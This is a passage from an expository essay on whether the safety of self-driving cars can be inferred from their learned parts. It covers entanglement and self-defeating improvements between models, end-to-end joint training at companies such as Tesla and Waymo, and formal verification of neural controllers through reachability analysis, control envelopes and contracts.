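1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

of such situations, and the planner will choose it. An error rate of one in a hundred has become a wrong decision about one time in twenty, although the planner did exactly what its designers intended.

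### "Changing anything changes everything"

The third complaint is that replacing one learned component can change how well another works, a dependence called entanglement. Sculley and colleagues, who ran large machine-learning systems at Google, popularized the idea with the slogan "changing anything changes everything". They start with a single model that has several inputs. If the typical values of one input change, retraining may alter the weights the model gives all the others. The same thing can happen between models. If one model's output has always been too high, a second model that uses it has probably learned to compensate, so correcting the first without notice makes the second wrong.

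"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes a habit that makes this worse. A team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Another team then adds a correction to the correction. Eventually nobody can improve any model in the chain without making the whole system worse, which the paper calls an improvement deadlock. The paper draws on experience, contains no experiments, and deals mainly with systems that process data rather than machines that move.

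*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) reports one of the early measurements, made on an image captioning system with three learned components. A detector listed the words that fitted a picture, a language model composed 500 possible captions from those words without access to the picture, and a third model chose the best caption. The researchers paid people to correct each component's output, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked other people to judge the captions for 1,000 images. Before any correction, 57.8% of the captions were satisfactory.

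Correcting the detector's nouns raised this to 69.1%. Correcting its verbs instead lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Nushi and colleagues blame the language model, which could not always make a sensible sentence from the right verbs and produced phrases like "a woman holding an office". But the drop is only seven images in a thousand, so it is safer to conclude that correcting the verbs did not help. On average, the components behaved more or less as separate parts, though the verbs and some individual images were exceptions. Correcting the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5, and correcting all of them together gained 29.1.

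Retraining the language model on the corrected words might have solved the problem, but Nushi and colleagues did not do this. A later study addressed this possibility.

### Self-defeating improvements

*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a machine-learning system as a graph. Each point is a model, and an arrow from model v to model w means that w receives v's output as an input. Model v is upstream of w, and w is downstream of v. The arrows never form a loop, so the graph leaves out any feedback through the physical world. Teams train the models separately, starting upstream. Each model has its own fixed test set and its own measure of loss, ℓ, where lower is better.

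Now a team replaces v with a new version v′ and retrains everything downstream by the same procedure as before, so that w becomes w′. The change is a self-defeating improvement if

ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

for at least one downstream model w. The retraining makes this a demanding definition. A downstream model that merely expects the old outputs doesn't count, because it has had the chance to adjust.

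To explain how a better input can leave a retrained model worse off, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's risk, meaning its expected loss, into parts. Let v estimate depth from images and let w detect pedestrians with the help of those estimates. Write R for the detector's risk, and compare four detectors:

- w*, the best conceivable detector, with no obligation to use v
- w†, the best conceivable detector that works from v's output
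- w‡, the best detector of the type the team has chosen, again working from v's output
- w, the detector that training actually produces

The distance between the actual detector and the best conceivable one is then

R(w) − R(w*) = [R(w†) − R(w*)] + [R(w‡) − R(w†)] + [R(w) − R(w‡)].

The middle terms cancel, so the equation is always true. The first bracket is the *upstream error*, which comes from what v discards or distorts. The second is the *approximation error*, which arises when the chosen type of detector is too simple to use v's output fully. The third is the *estimation error*, which comes from limited training data and an imperfect training procedure.

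Some invented error rates show how an improvement can backfire:

| Detector | With old depth model | With new depth model |
|---|---|---|
| Best conceivable | 2% | 2% |
| Best conceivable, using the depth estimates | 10% | 9% |
| Best of the chosen type | 14% | 15% |
| Actually trained | 20% | 23% |

The new depth estimates contain more of what a detector needs, so the upstream error falls from 8 points to 7. But they are harder to use, so the approximation error rises from 4 points to 6, the estimation error rises from 6 to 8, and the real detector ends up 3 points worse. In one of the paper's illustrations, the downstream classifier can only draw a straight line between two groups of points. The improved upstream model puts the points closer to their true positions, but a straight line no longer separates the groups.

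The upstream error itself can also rise if the upstream team measures success by something the downstream task doesn't need. A network may get better at telling dogs from cats by representing all dogs similarly, which makes it harder for a downstream model to identify breeds.

### When two errors cancel

Model w may also depend on two upstream models. Suppose a car has to pass between a kerb on its left and a parked van on its right. Model u estimates the distance from the car's centre to the kerb, model v estimates the distance to the van, and model w adds the two to find the width of the gap. The true distances are 1.0 m and 1.2 m, so the gap is 2.2 m wide.

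On cambered roads, where the surface slopes sideways, both models place the car 0.3 m too far to the left. Model u then gives 0.7 m and model v gives 1.5 m. The errors cancel in the sum, which is still 2.2 m, so w is right on every road.

The team responsible for u notices the problem with cambered roads and fixes it. Model u now gives 1.0 m everywhere, but v still gives 1.5 m on a cambered road, so w reports a gap of 2.5 m there. Retraining w cannot repair this if w receives only the two distances and cambered and flat roads produce similar readings, because w then cannot tell which kind of road the car is on. If half the roads are cambered, w can learn to subtract the average error of 0.15 m. It will then be wrong by 0.15 m on every road, whereas before the fix to u it was right on all of them.

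Wu and colleagues use the term "compatibility error" for the part of the upstream error that exists because v is not the best model to pair with u. Before u was corrected, the best model to pair with it was one with the opposite error, which v had. Now that u is correct, correcting v as well would make w right again. This is one reason some developers prefer to train all the networks together.

Wu and colleagues give a similar example with two classifiers whose errors offset each other. In another example, an improved model starts to make exactly the same predictions as its neighbour, so the downstream model effectively receives one prediction instead of two. They admit that such cases may look contrived, but take them seriously because models trained on related tasks often have related errors. In the road example, both models make the same mistake about where the car is.

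### The stereo-vision experiment

Wu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a system that a self-driving car might use, with data from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. The system estimates depth from two cameras mounted side by side. A point in the scene appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and the difference is its disparity. Depth is a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 390, which is about right for KITTI's cameras, a car at 10 m has a disparity of 39 pixels and a car at 50 m has a disparity of 7.8 pixels. Estimating the disparity one pixel too low therefore adds about 0.3 m to the nearer car's estimated distance and about 7 m to the farther one's.

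They trained one disparity network to minimise its average error in depth, which gives a lot of weight to errors about distant objects, and another to minimise its average error in disparity. Measured by disparity error, the second network was better, at 1.21 against 1.28. A fixed formula turned each network's output into a 3D point cloud. The researchers then trained separate detectors for cars and pedestrians on each network's point clouds, using two designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The scores below are average precision for 3D boxes, which ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections. The last column shows the detectors' scores with the true disparities.

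| Detector | Old network | Improved network | True disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN, cars | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Frustum PointNet, cars | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Point-RCNN, pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Frustum PointNet, pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Improving the disparity network made both car detectors slightly worse and one pedestrian detector much worse. Wu and colleagues think the upstream error rose for cars. The improved network was more accurate for nearby points but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars in the recordings are fairly far away.

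The loss for pedestrians is more puzzling, because the researchers scored only those within 20 m, where the improved network had the advantage. But the detectors had also trained on pedestrians farther away, whose point clouds were now noisier, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn the shape of a person. When they retrained the detectors on nearby pedestrians only, the loss disappeared. With the improved network, Point-RCNN's score rose from 30.53 to 34.20, and Frustum PointNet's rose from 44.10 to 46.14. Point-RCNN still gained nothing overall, because it had scored 34.42 with the old network after training on all the pedestrians.

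The braking proof still held with a better distance sensor because every reading from the new sensor also satisfied the old guarantee. A drop in average error from 1.28 to 1.21 does not ensure this, because some errors can grow while others shrink, as happened here.

### How far one small study reaches

The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen with realistic components. It does not show how often they happen. Wu and colleagues tried one upstream change on one dataset and reported a single value for each combination, without a margin of error. Training involves chance, and a difference of about one point for cars could be little more than that. The fall of almost 7 points for pedestrians is harder to dismiss, but it occurred with only one of the two detectors. (The other lost about 2 points on a second measure, which compares the boxes as seen from above.)

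Another fair objection is that the result for cars was due to a badly chosen measure. The new network might not have counted as an improvement if it had been judged by depth accuracy at the distances where most cars are. Downstream teams could partly remedy this by telling upstream teams which errors matter. But a bad measure doesn't explain the result for the pedestrian detector, which got worse even though its inputs had improved at the distances that mattered.

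Later studies of complete driving systems provide related evidence, although none of those described here repeats Wu and colleagues' design. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected networks that predict the movements of other road users to two conventional planners, and ran each combination in 50 simulated scenes. One planner used only the most likely prediction for each road user, while the other prepared for several. A smaller version of one prediction network, with 86% fewer parameters, had an average error of 0.64 m, against 0.60 m for the full version. With the planner that prepared for several predictions, the smaller version drove better, scoring 0.850 against 0.818 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the other planner, both versions scored 0.697.

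A crude predictor that extrapolated everyone's present motion also scored 0.697 with the simpler planner, although its errors were several times larger. It came last with the other planner. The value of a more accurate predictor therefore depended on which planner used its output. The sample was only fifty scenes, so the difference between the larger and smaller networks' collision rates with the more cautious planner, 8% and 2%, amounts to three scenes.

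Some evidence points the other way. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that the usual accuracy scores for object detectors correlated strongly with how well a complete system drove. It used only one planner, and warns that others might respond to different features of the detections. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tested a method of adapting published detectors to new vehicles. With the improved detections, a planner called PDM-Closed succeeded more often for all three detectors tested, mainly because it had fewer collisions. A second planner, Diffusion Planner, also did better with the two detectors trained on the nuScenes dataset. But even with perfect information about nearby objects, Diffusion Planner succeeded in only 56.8% of the test events, so its own weaknesses limited what better detection could achieve.

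These findings are compatible. Large improvements in a component usually improve the system, as the last column of the stereo results also suggests, while small ones may have no effect or make it worse. An engineer can use this pattern to decide where to spend a budget, but a safety case can't rely on it because it needs a claim about a specific replacement in a specific car.

### Twenty-eight models in one driving system

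All these experiments involve only a few models. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) read the code of Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and found 28 learned models in about 620,000 lines. These recognise traffic lights, find lanes, detect obstacles and predict where other road users will go. The models do not all run together. For example, Apollo has four alternative networks for detecting obstacles with a camera, and developers choose one in a configuration file.

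Apollo's models use each other's outputs in several ways. In the simplest, one network finds the traffic lights in an image and passes each to one of three other networks, chosen by the light's shape, to identify its colour. Less obviously, Apollo uses the detected lane lines to calibrate the camera, then uses that calibration to correct the positions of obstacles. A new lane network could therefore shift the reported position of a pedestrian, although the lane and obstacle teams might not think of their models as connected. Apollo also combines the outputs of several models, such as the lane lines and a nearby vehicle's recorded movements, as the input to another model that predicts where the vehicle will go.

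Apollo uses hand-written rules between its models. One rule records a traffic light's colour as unknown if no colour reaches a probability of 0.5. Suppose an overconfident network gives a dim red light a 0.6 probability of being red, and a better-calibrated replacement gives it 0.48. The replacement may be better by any reasonable measure, but the unchanged rule now records the colour as unknown. Another rule can sometimes fill in the colour from a moment earlier, so an engineer has to consider both rules and the network together to know what the car will do.

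Baidu's engineers defined the messages that pass between these models. A message about an obstacle has a field for its type, which may be a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or one of several kinds of unknown object. This specifies the interface's format, which is useful, but it does not limit when the type may be wrong. Testing did not make up for the missing limit. Peng and colleagues found that Apollo's automated tests exercised only 13.3% of the branches in its code, although Apollo's developers told them that perception had received extra attention.

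The count is for an old release, but newer systems also contain many learned parts. According to *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving software and hardware, Apollo 9.0 still has separate networks for camera images, laser scans, the location and colour of traffic lights, and lanes. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues write in *Towards ML Integration* (2024) that perception in a robot or a self-driving car can easily involve more than 30 models.

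### Are conventional parts any better specified?

The contrast may make conventional software look better than it is. In practice, few conventional systems reach the ideal of the braking proof either. Their specifications are often out of date or incomplete, like the Mars lander's, and programs come to depend on undocumented behaviour. Sculley and colleagues borrowed the idea of technical debt from conventional programming, and one of their examples is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code still in its system.

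Much of this objection is right, especially against the argument from entanglement. Conventional modules also compensate for each other's faults, so correcting one fault can expose another. The usual defences are similar for conventional and learned components. Sculley and colleagues recommend keeping a frozen copy of an upstream model in use until engineers have checked the new version with everything that depends on it, although the copy becomes outdated and engineers must maintain both versions.

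The argument from missing specifications holds up better. After the lander was lost, an engineer could write in one sentence that the software must ignore any touchdown signal that arrives before the sensors are needed, and another engineer could check the code against that requirement. After a network misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat, the developers can add pictures of that coat and retrain the network, but they can't state the general requirement it violated in a form that anyone could check against its parameters. Retraining may also change the network's response to unrelated images, whereas a programmer who edits one branch of a program can usually work out which other cases the edit affects.

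The difficulty lies in the task, though, and not in learning alone. A hand-written pedestrian detector would have no specification over pixels either, and engineers can specify some learned components exactly. For example, if a team trains a network to reproduce a large table of steering commands in order to save memory, the table gives the correct output for every entry. The difference in kind therefore applies to components that interpret the world through cameras and similar sensors. Only one of the five parts of the braking system does this, but the tracker, the planner and the brakes all depend on its output.

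## The view that training the whole system together solves the problem

Wu and colleagues trained their models one after another, each on its own metric, so an upstream team could improve its model while making the next one worse. Many developers of self-driving cars think this way of training is at fault. They connect the networks and train them all at once on how well the car drives, which is called end-to-end or joint training. Each network then learns to supply what the next one needs, and engineers don't have to decide beforehand what should pass between them.

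### How the driving error reaches the camera network

A training algorithm works out, for every parameter, how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, and the algorithm moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Suppose a perception network with a parameter θ produces an output z, and a planner uses z to drive. If L is the loss on the driving, then

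∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂θ.

The first factor on the right measures how much a change in the perception output worsens the driving. Training a perception network separately leaves this factor out. If a 2 m error in the position of a distant parked car makes no difference to the driving, the factor is close to zero, and joint training hardly changes the network in response to the error. In the stereo experiment, someone had to choose between depth error and disparity error, and the choice mattered. Joint training removes the need for that choice because the driving loss determines how much each perception error counts.

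Training the whole system together can fix the error in the example of the car passing between a kerb and a parked van. On a cambered road, the corrected kerb model gave the true distance of 1.0 m, but the van model gave 1.5 m instead of 1.2 m, so the gap came out as 2.5 m instead of 2.2 m. Retraining the model that added the distances could not fix this, but the kerb and van models receive the image, which includes the slope of the road, so they can learn to give different distances on cambered roads.

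If the two estimates are u and v and the loss is (u + v − 2.2)², the gradient with respect to each is 2 × (2.5 − 2.2) = 0.6. If training can adjust the two estimates equally easily, it lowers both by the same amount until they add up to 2.2 m, at u = 0.85 m and v = 1.35 m.

The car now has the correct gap. However, the kerb estimate, which was right before, is now 0.15 m too short, and the van estimate is still 0.15 m too long. The loss contained no information about which model caused the error. This is harmless if the planner needs only the gap. But if other software uses the kerb distance to keep the wheels off the pavement, it will get a wrong number even though the system has passed its test.

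Engineers can prevent this by training the intermediate outputs as well:

L = (u + v − 2.2)² + (u − 1.0)² + (v − 1.2)².

This loss is zero only when both distances are correct. It requires labels for the true distances, and somebody has to decide that distances are worth labelling. In a real car, the intermediate outputs would be detected objects, lane lines or predicted movements. These outputs also help the network to learn. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early networks that went straight from sensors to a path, without these outputs, as hard to interpret and optimise.

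### What a list of objects leaves out

The other argument for joint training is that hand-made interfaces throw information away. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, calls the usual interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and lossy. He shows one video of a car waiting for chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road, and another of a car backing up and driving round geese standing in the road. A message listing "bird, stationary" could fit both the straggler and the geese. In the February talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy asks whether a team building a modular system would have to write a chicken leg detector.

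The resets in Uber's Tempe tracker are a more serious example. A learned interface could have passed on the evidence for both "bicycle" and "vehicle", along with the object's movement, and nobody would have needed to write a rule for switching between the two labels.

### UniAD, and a test that a blind network could pass

*Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023) introduced UniAD, the best-known research system of this kind. One network tracks road users, maps the road, forecasts movements, predicts which patches of ground will be occupied and plans the car's path. Its parts exchange queries, which are lists of learned numbers, instead of boxes around objects. The paper argues that queries take in more of the scene than boxes do, and that this reduces the effect of earlier parts' errors on later ones.

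The system in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* was not trained entirely end to end. Shanghai AI Laboratory's slides on the paper show that the developers first trained the perception parts together with an encoder that turns camera images into a bird's-eye view. They then froze the encoder and trained perception, prediction and planning together, so planning errors never changed the encoder.

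The developers tested UniAD on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. The network receives a recording up to some moment and proposes a path for the next three seconds. The test measures how far this path lies from the one the human driver took and how often a car following it would have hit something. HyperAI's *Trajectory Planning On Nuscenes*, a table of published results, gives UniAD an average collision rate of 0.31%, against 0.71% for an earlier network called ST-P3. One second ahead, UniAD's path was 0.48 m from the human driver's, compared with 1.33 m for ST-P3.

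ST-P3 was also an end-to-end network, so this comparison favours UniAD's design but does not test joint training against separate training. The developers' experiments with different combinations of tasks are more relevant. Tracking and mapping improved the forecasts, while forecasts and occupancy predictions improved the plans, which suggests that the parts learned to improve one another's results.

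The open-loop nuScenes test turned out to be weak. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) re-examined it with AD-MLP, a simple network that receives no camera images. HyperAI lists AD-MLP's collision rate as 0.19%, which is lower than UniAD's, but papers have calculated these averages in different ways, so the difference may mean little. *Is Ego Status All You Need* (2024) confirmed that a network given only the car's own state, such as its speed, performs on par with the leading methods. Such a network can score well because carrying on as before is usually close to what the human driver did.

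*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) adds that nobody had shown UniAD driving in a closed loop. *ProDrive* (2026) still credits UniAD with establishing that joint optimisation significantly reduces the compounding of errors between modules. The test is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a network without cameras does about as well on it.

### What the companies do

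Developers have nevertheless widely adopted joint training. Tesla's network turns camera video and other sensor data into the next steering and acceleration commands. According to Teslarati, Elluswamy wrote that the gradients flow "all the way from controls to sensor inputs". The network can also identify objects, traffic lights and road boundaries, or describe the scene in words, and engineers use these outputs for debugging. In a June 2026 talk, also titled *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy said that each car has two computers with copies of the network that cross-check each other. This protects against a broken chip but offers little protection against a mistake learned in training, because both copies contain it.

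Waymo also sends error signals back through its whole model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says the components exchange embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers, but the model also produces objects and a road layout that engineers and other software can read. A separate layer checks each path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this layer "non-negotiable". It also dismisses the older style of many small models as "modular spaghetti", which is roughly what Peng and colleagues found in Apollo.

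Wayve, a British company, is closer to Tesla. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, says in the Sequoia Capital interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that combinations of hand-written rules and learned driving often get "the worst of both worlds". But Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and reports finding no details of how it works. Nvidia openly runs an end-to-end network alongside a safety-certified perception and planning system, and its software is in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA.

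These companies are describing their own products, and Understanding AI suggests that the differences are probably smaller than any of them admits. It also cites Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, who says that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, not how they build it. Developers can build a system from separate modules and still train them together on a single measure of driving error.

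### The interactions move inside

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, object that treating a large model as one component only seems to reduce interaction effects, because the model combines many components, inputs and human choices. For example, after joint training of the kerb and van estimates, a diagram could show a single box that outputs the width of the gap. The box still contains two estimates with opposite errors, and if later training corrects only one, the width will be wrong again.

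Hazard analysis faces the same difficulty. Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) point out in *UniSTPA* that an ordinary STPA diagram shows an end-to-end network as one controller, which hides hazards that arise between its internal parts. They extended the method to those parts and to each stage of development, and applied it to a motorway driving function. One hazard they list is a training objective that puts efficient cruising ahead of safe merging. Their analysis was possible because the system they studied keeps perception, navigation and planning as distinct modules with explicit interfaces. There would be much less for the method to analyse in a network without such modules, and they offer no evidence that it has prevented an accident.

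It is also unclear how to write contracts for such a network. The braking controller relied on a distance reading accurate to within 1 m. If perception instead passes on a few hundred learned numbers, none of them is in metres, and nobody knows how much error in them the planner can tolerate. Faults are also harder to locate after a crash. Elluswamy concedes that Tesla once preferred modules because they were much easier to debug.

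Joint training can also create conflicts between tasks that share parameters. Suppose detection works best when a shared parameter θ equals 1, and smooth driving works best when it equals 3, with losses (θ − 1)² and (θ − 3)². Training on the sum stops at θ = 2, where the two gradients are +2 and −2 and cancel, although this value is not the best for either task. If the developers give detection three times the weight, training stops at 1.5. By choosing the weight, they decide how much detection performance to give up for smoother driving.

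A bigger network can have separate parameters for each task. Elluswamy argues that, with enough capacity, Tesla can improve many behaviours at once and avoid what he calls a "whack-a-mole problem", where fixing one thing breaks another. He also says that the car's computer and power supply are limited, which restricts how big the network can be.

When the whole system is trained together, retraining can affect any part of the driving, so an update meant to improve behaviour near school buses may also change how the car treats cyclists. Tesla relies on evaluation before release, which includes replaying old failures in a simulator that is itself a neural network. In one replay, the newer version gave more room to a pedestrian walking a dog at night, whom an earlier version had driven too close to. This is good evidence of how the newer version treats that pedestrian, but it doesn't show what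 else the update changed.

### Keeping outputs that engineers can read

Supporters of joint training reply that a jointly trained system can still produce intermediate outputs, but how much these help depends on whether the system uses them to drive. Elluswamy says that "the only thing that actually matters in the car is the control actions", and that engineers can detach the other outputs when the car is on the road. Such a network could correctly identify a pedestrian in an intermediate output and still drive on, because the steering calculation need not use that output.

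The supplement to *Planning Oriented Autonomous Driving* explains that after UniAD plans a path, a further step moves that path away from ground the network predicts will be occupied. The carmaker-backed developer Motional went further with MIT researchers and built CW-Net, a network in which readable concepts trigger the car's actions. If the car brakes, the system can name the concept responsible. Motional contrasts this with explanations in ordinary language, which are easy to understand but may be inaccurate. The team drove a car with CW-Net on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator at the wheel.

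Waymo engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the sensor module lists every object, which restores a way to test that component. But the module also passes embeddings to the path planner, and a complete list of objects doesn't show that the embeddings are right. A contract on the list would cover only part of what the module sends to the planner.

Others would judge the car as a whole. Kendall talks about building a "behavioral safety case", based on what the vehicle does, and thinks it naive to expect an engineer to trace every action to a single cause. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), from the University of Warwick, shows one way to organise such a case for an end-to-end vehicle. It divides the argument under headings adapted from factory quality control and requires the people making the case to list "defeaters", or reasons why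 a claim might be false.

This is a fair answer, since a safety case need not follow the structure of the software, and the American braking rules also specify tests of complete cars. But developers can then no longer infer the car's safety from guarantees about perception and planning, so the safety case has to rely more on tests and operating records.

### One component with a much larger specification

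Joint training may well produce systems that drive better, and the companies' choices suggest that they think so. It also leaves engineers with a single component to guarantee, so they no longer have to combine a guarantee for perception with one for planning. But that component's specification has to cover the entire driving task. Engineers who could not specify what a pedestrian is in terms of pixels would now have to specify good driving that way. Elluswamy puts the input at roughly two billion tokens, or small pieces of data, for 30 seconds of driving, from which the network must produce two correct numbers.

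A jointly trained network still has to work with brakes, passengers and remote staff. The agent in Michigan could have given the same wrong answer to a car with one network or thirty. Developers who want guarantees as well as good driving have to route some of the information through outputs with a physical meaning, such as distances and occupied ground, and make the car's actions depend on them. This may reduce performance, a loss that joint training was supposed to avoid.

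## The view that proofs can still be composed

Some specialists in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove properties of programs and machines, would rather keep the parts separate than merge them through joint training, and change what they require of the learned ones. They think engineers can still infer the safety of the whole from results about the parts, as long as each result is feasible to obtain. The result can be a proof for a small network that steers using a few measurements, but is more likely to be a table of error rates for a large network that interprets camera images.

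### Following every state the machine could reach

A neural controller is a network that takes a few physical quantities, such as a distance and a speed, and outputs a command. Engineers can write its specification in metres and seconds, so they don't have to describe pedestrians in pixels. But the controller works in a closed loop, so checking its commands one at a time doesn't show where a long series of them will take the car.

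Reachability analysis follows the whole loop between the network and the machine it controls. A tool starts with the set of all states the machine might be in and calculates every command the network could give in those states. It then uses the physics to calculate every state the machine could reach a moment later, and repeats the process. If none of these states is a crash, the machine is safe for the period covered.

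The exact sets soon become too complicated to store, so the tool encloses each one in a simpler shape, such as a box, which also includes some states the machine can't reach. This over-approximation is safe because it leaves out no reachable state, but the tool has to follow the extra states too, and they produce more extra states at the next step.

Suppose a car starts up to 1 m to either side of the lane's centre, and at each step the controller moves it back by half its offset. The true range of offsets halves at each step. But suppose a crude tool stores only the range of offsets (−1 m to 1 m) and the range of corrections (−0.5 m to 0.5 m), not which correction goes with which offset. Its results must then include a car that is 1 m to the right and moves another 0.5 m to the right, so its range grows to 1.5 m on either side. After ten steps, the tool's range extends to 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 m on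 either side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

Real tools keep track of most of these dependencies, but they lose some precision at each step. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, point out that the error accumulates, so a proof about a long drive needs very precise approximations. They avoided proving safety over a long drive all at once by dividing a simulated race track into five types of segment: straights, left and right turns, and sharp left and right turns. For each type, they proved that a car starting anywhere in an entry region reaches an exit region without touching a wall. They also proved that the exit from any segment leads safely into the entry region of any other. The approximation starts afresh at each segment, and the result covers every track that can be built from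 these five types.

Their car has a separate controller network for each type of segment, and another network that uses laser measurements to choose between them. The proof doesn't assume that this choice is right. For example, at the start of a sharp bend, the laser may not reach the corner, so the car may still be using its controller for straights, and the proof includes that case. The proof therefore covers an interaction between learned components, although the components are small and the car exists only in a simulator.

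### Guarantees without a time limit

Another solution avoids following the car through time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer presented one such method, VerSAILLE, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). It uses a control envelope, a rule stating which commands are allowed in each state. Engineers first prove, without reference to any network, that a machine stays safe for ever if it always obeys the envelope. They then prove that the network always obeys it.

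The car from the braking proof shows how this works. It can slow down at 8 m/s², so from speed v it needs v²/16 metres to stop. Let d be its distance from a stationary obstacle, and suppose that every 0.2 seconds the network chooses whether to coast or brake fully. The envelope has two rules:

- Full braking is always allowed.
- Coasting is allowed only if d − 0.2v > v²/16, so that the car will still have room to stop after 0.2 seconds.

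At 20 m/s, the network may therefore coast only if the obstacle is more than 29 m away. If the car has room to stop now, it will still have room after either permitted command. A condition that every permitted step preserves is called an invariant. If this one holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps.

The only remaining question about the network concerns a single step. Is there any distance and speed at which the car still has room to stop, coasting is forbidden, and the network coasts anyway? A verification tool can search for such a state without simulating the drive. (The v² in the rule is awkward because most of these tools accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues added a procedure that replaces each curve with straight-line bounds and then checks any apparent violation against the exact curve.)

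Teuber and colleagues tried the method on neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. There is a separate network for each previous piece of advice. They checked eight of them for cases in which the other aircraft flies level, leaving out the advice that there is no conflict. The networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and the other six were unsafe. In one case, the advice changed from climbing to descending, which led to a near collision six seconds later. For each unsafe network, the tool listed every region of states in which the advice broke the envelope, from about 5,000 regions to nearly 50,000. Developers can use such a list to retrain the network or to decide when a fallback should take over.

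They also trained a network to steer an airship in changing wind. It performed very well in trials, and only verification revealed that it was provably unsafe in large parts of its input range, where an unlikely gust could make it fail.

VerSAILLE's two proofs use different software, and its developers joined them by hand. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, automated this join with a language called Vehicle. An engineer writes the network's specification once, and Vehicle translates it both for a network verifier and for a proof assistant, which is a program that checks mathematical proofs. Write N for the network, S for the ordinary software around it, W for the physical world, ψ for the network's specification and Φ for the safety of the whole system. The two things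 to prove are

ψ(N), and for every controller f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f))).

The first half of the proof concerns only the network, and the second holds for any controller that meets the specification. If the developers retrain the network, they have to repeat only the first half. The braking proof offered the same freedom to replace a part, which entanglement usually takes away.

Their running example is a car on a straight road in a crosswind. At each step the wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the sensor's reading of the car's position is wrong by at most 0.25. The network receives the current reading x₀ and the previous one x₁, and its output is added to the car's sideways velocity. Its specification is that, whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the centre,

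|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25.

In other words, the output must be within 1.25 of −(x₀ − x₁) − x₀. The first term cancels the car's drift since the last reading, and the second brings the car back to the centre. Three errors remain at the next step: up to 1.25 from the network's deviation from the ideal output, up to 1 from a change in the wind, and up to 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75 from the sensor. These add up to 3, so the car stays within 3 units of the centre. The next reading is then within 3.25, so the specification applies again, and the argument repeats for as long as the car drives.

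Daggitt and colleagues checked this proof in four proof assistants and completed a similar one for a medical device whose physics changes continuously. The crosswind proof, however, depends on the sensor never being wrong by more than 0.25. If a camera and a perception network supply the position, somebody still has to justify that limit.

### What perception would have to guarantee

An engineer can at least work out which limit the rest of the system needs. At 20 m/s, the braking controller could tolerate readings up to 1 m too high. At 10 m/s, the car needs only 6.25 m to stop and covers 2 m before full braking begins, so it must start to react at least 8.25 m from the obstacle. Since it brakes at a reading of 30 m or less, a reading could be more than 21 m too high without causing a crash. Engineers can work backwards from the hazard like this to require accurate perception only where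 the car needs it.

In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components*, Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu (2018) proposed putting contracts around the network. In their example, a car must stop within 3 seconds when a traffic light is red. They divided this requirement into two contracts. The first requires the brakes and the vehicle to stop the car within 3 seconds whenever the network outputs "red", and the second requires the network to output "red" whenever the light is red. An ordinary verification tool can prove the first contract, but the second is hard to prove without a formal specification of which inputs show a red light.

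Their answer was to prove the second contract in patches. An algorithm groups training inputs that are close together and share a label. For each group with centre c and radius r, a verifier then tries to prove that

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c),

that is, that the network gives every input in the region the same label. The network's contract is the collection of all the regions for which this succeeds. The contract can also rule out only the dangerous mistakes. For example, an engineer might accept a network that sometimes mistakes green for yellow, as long as it never mistakes red for green.

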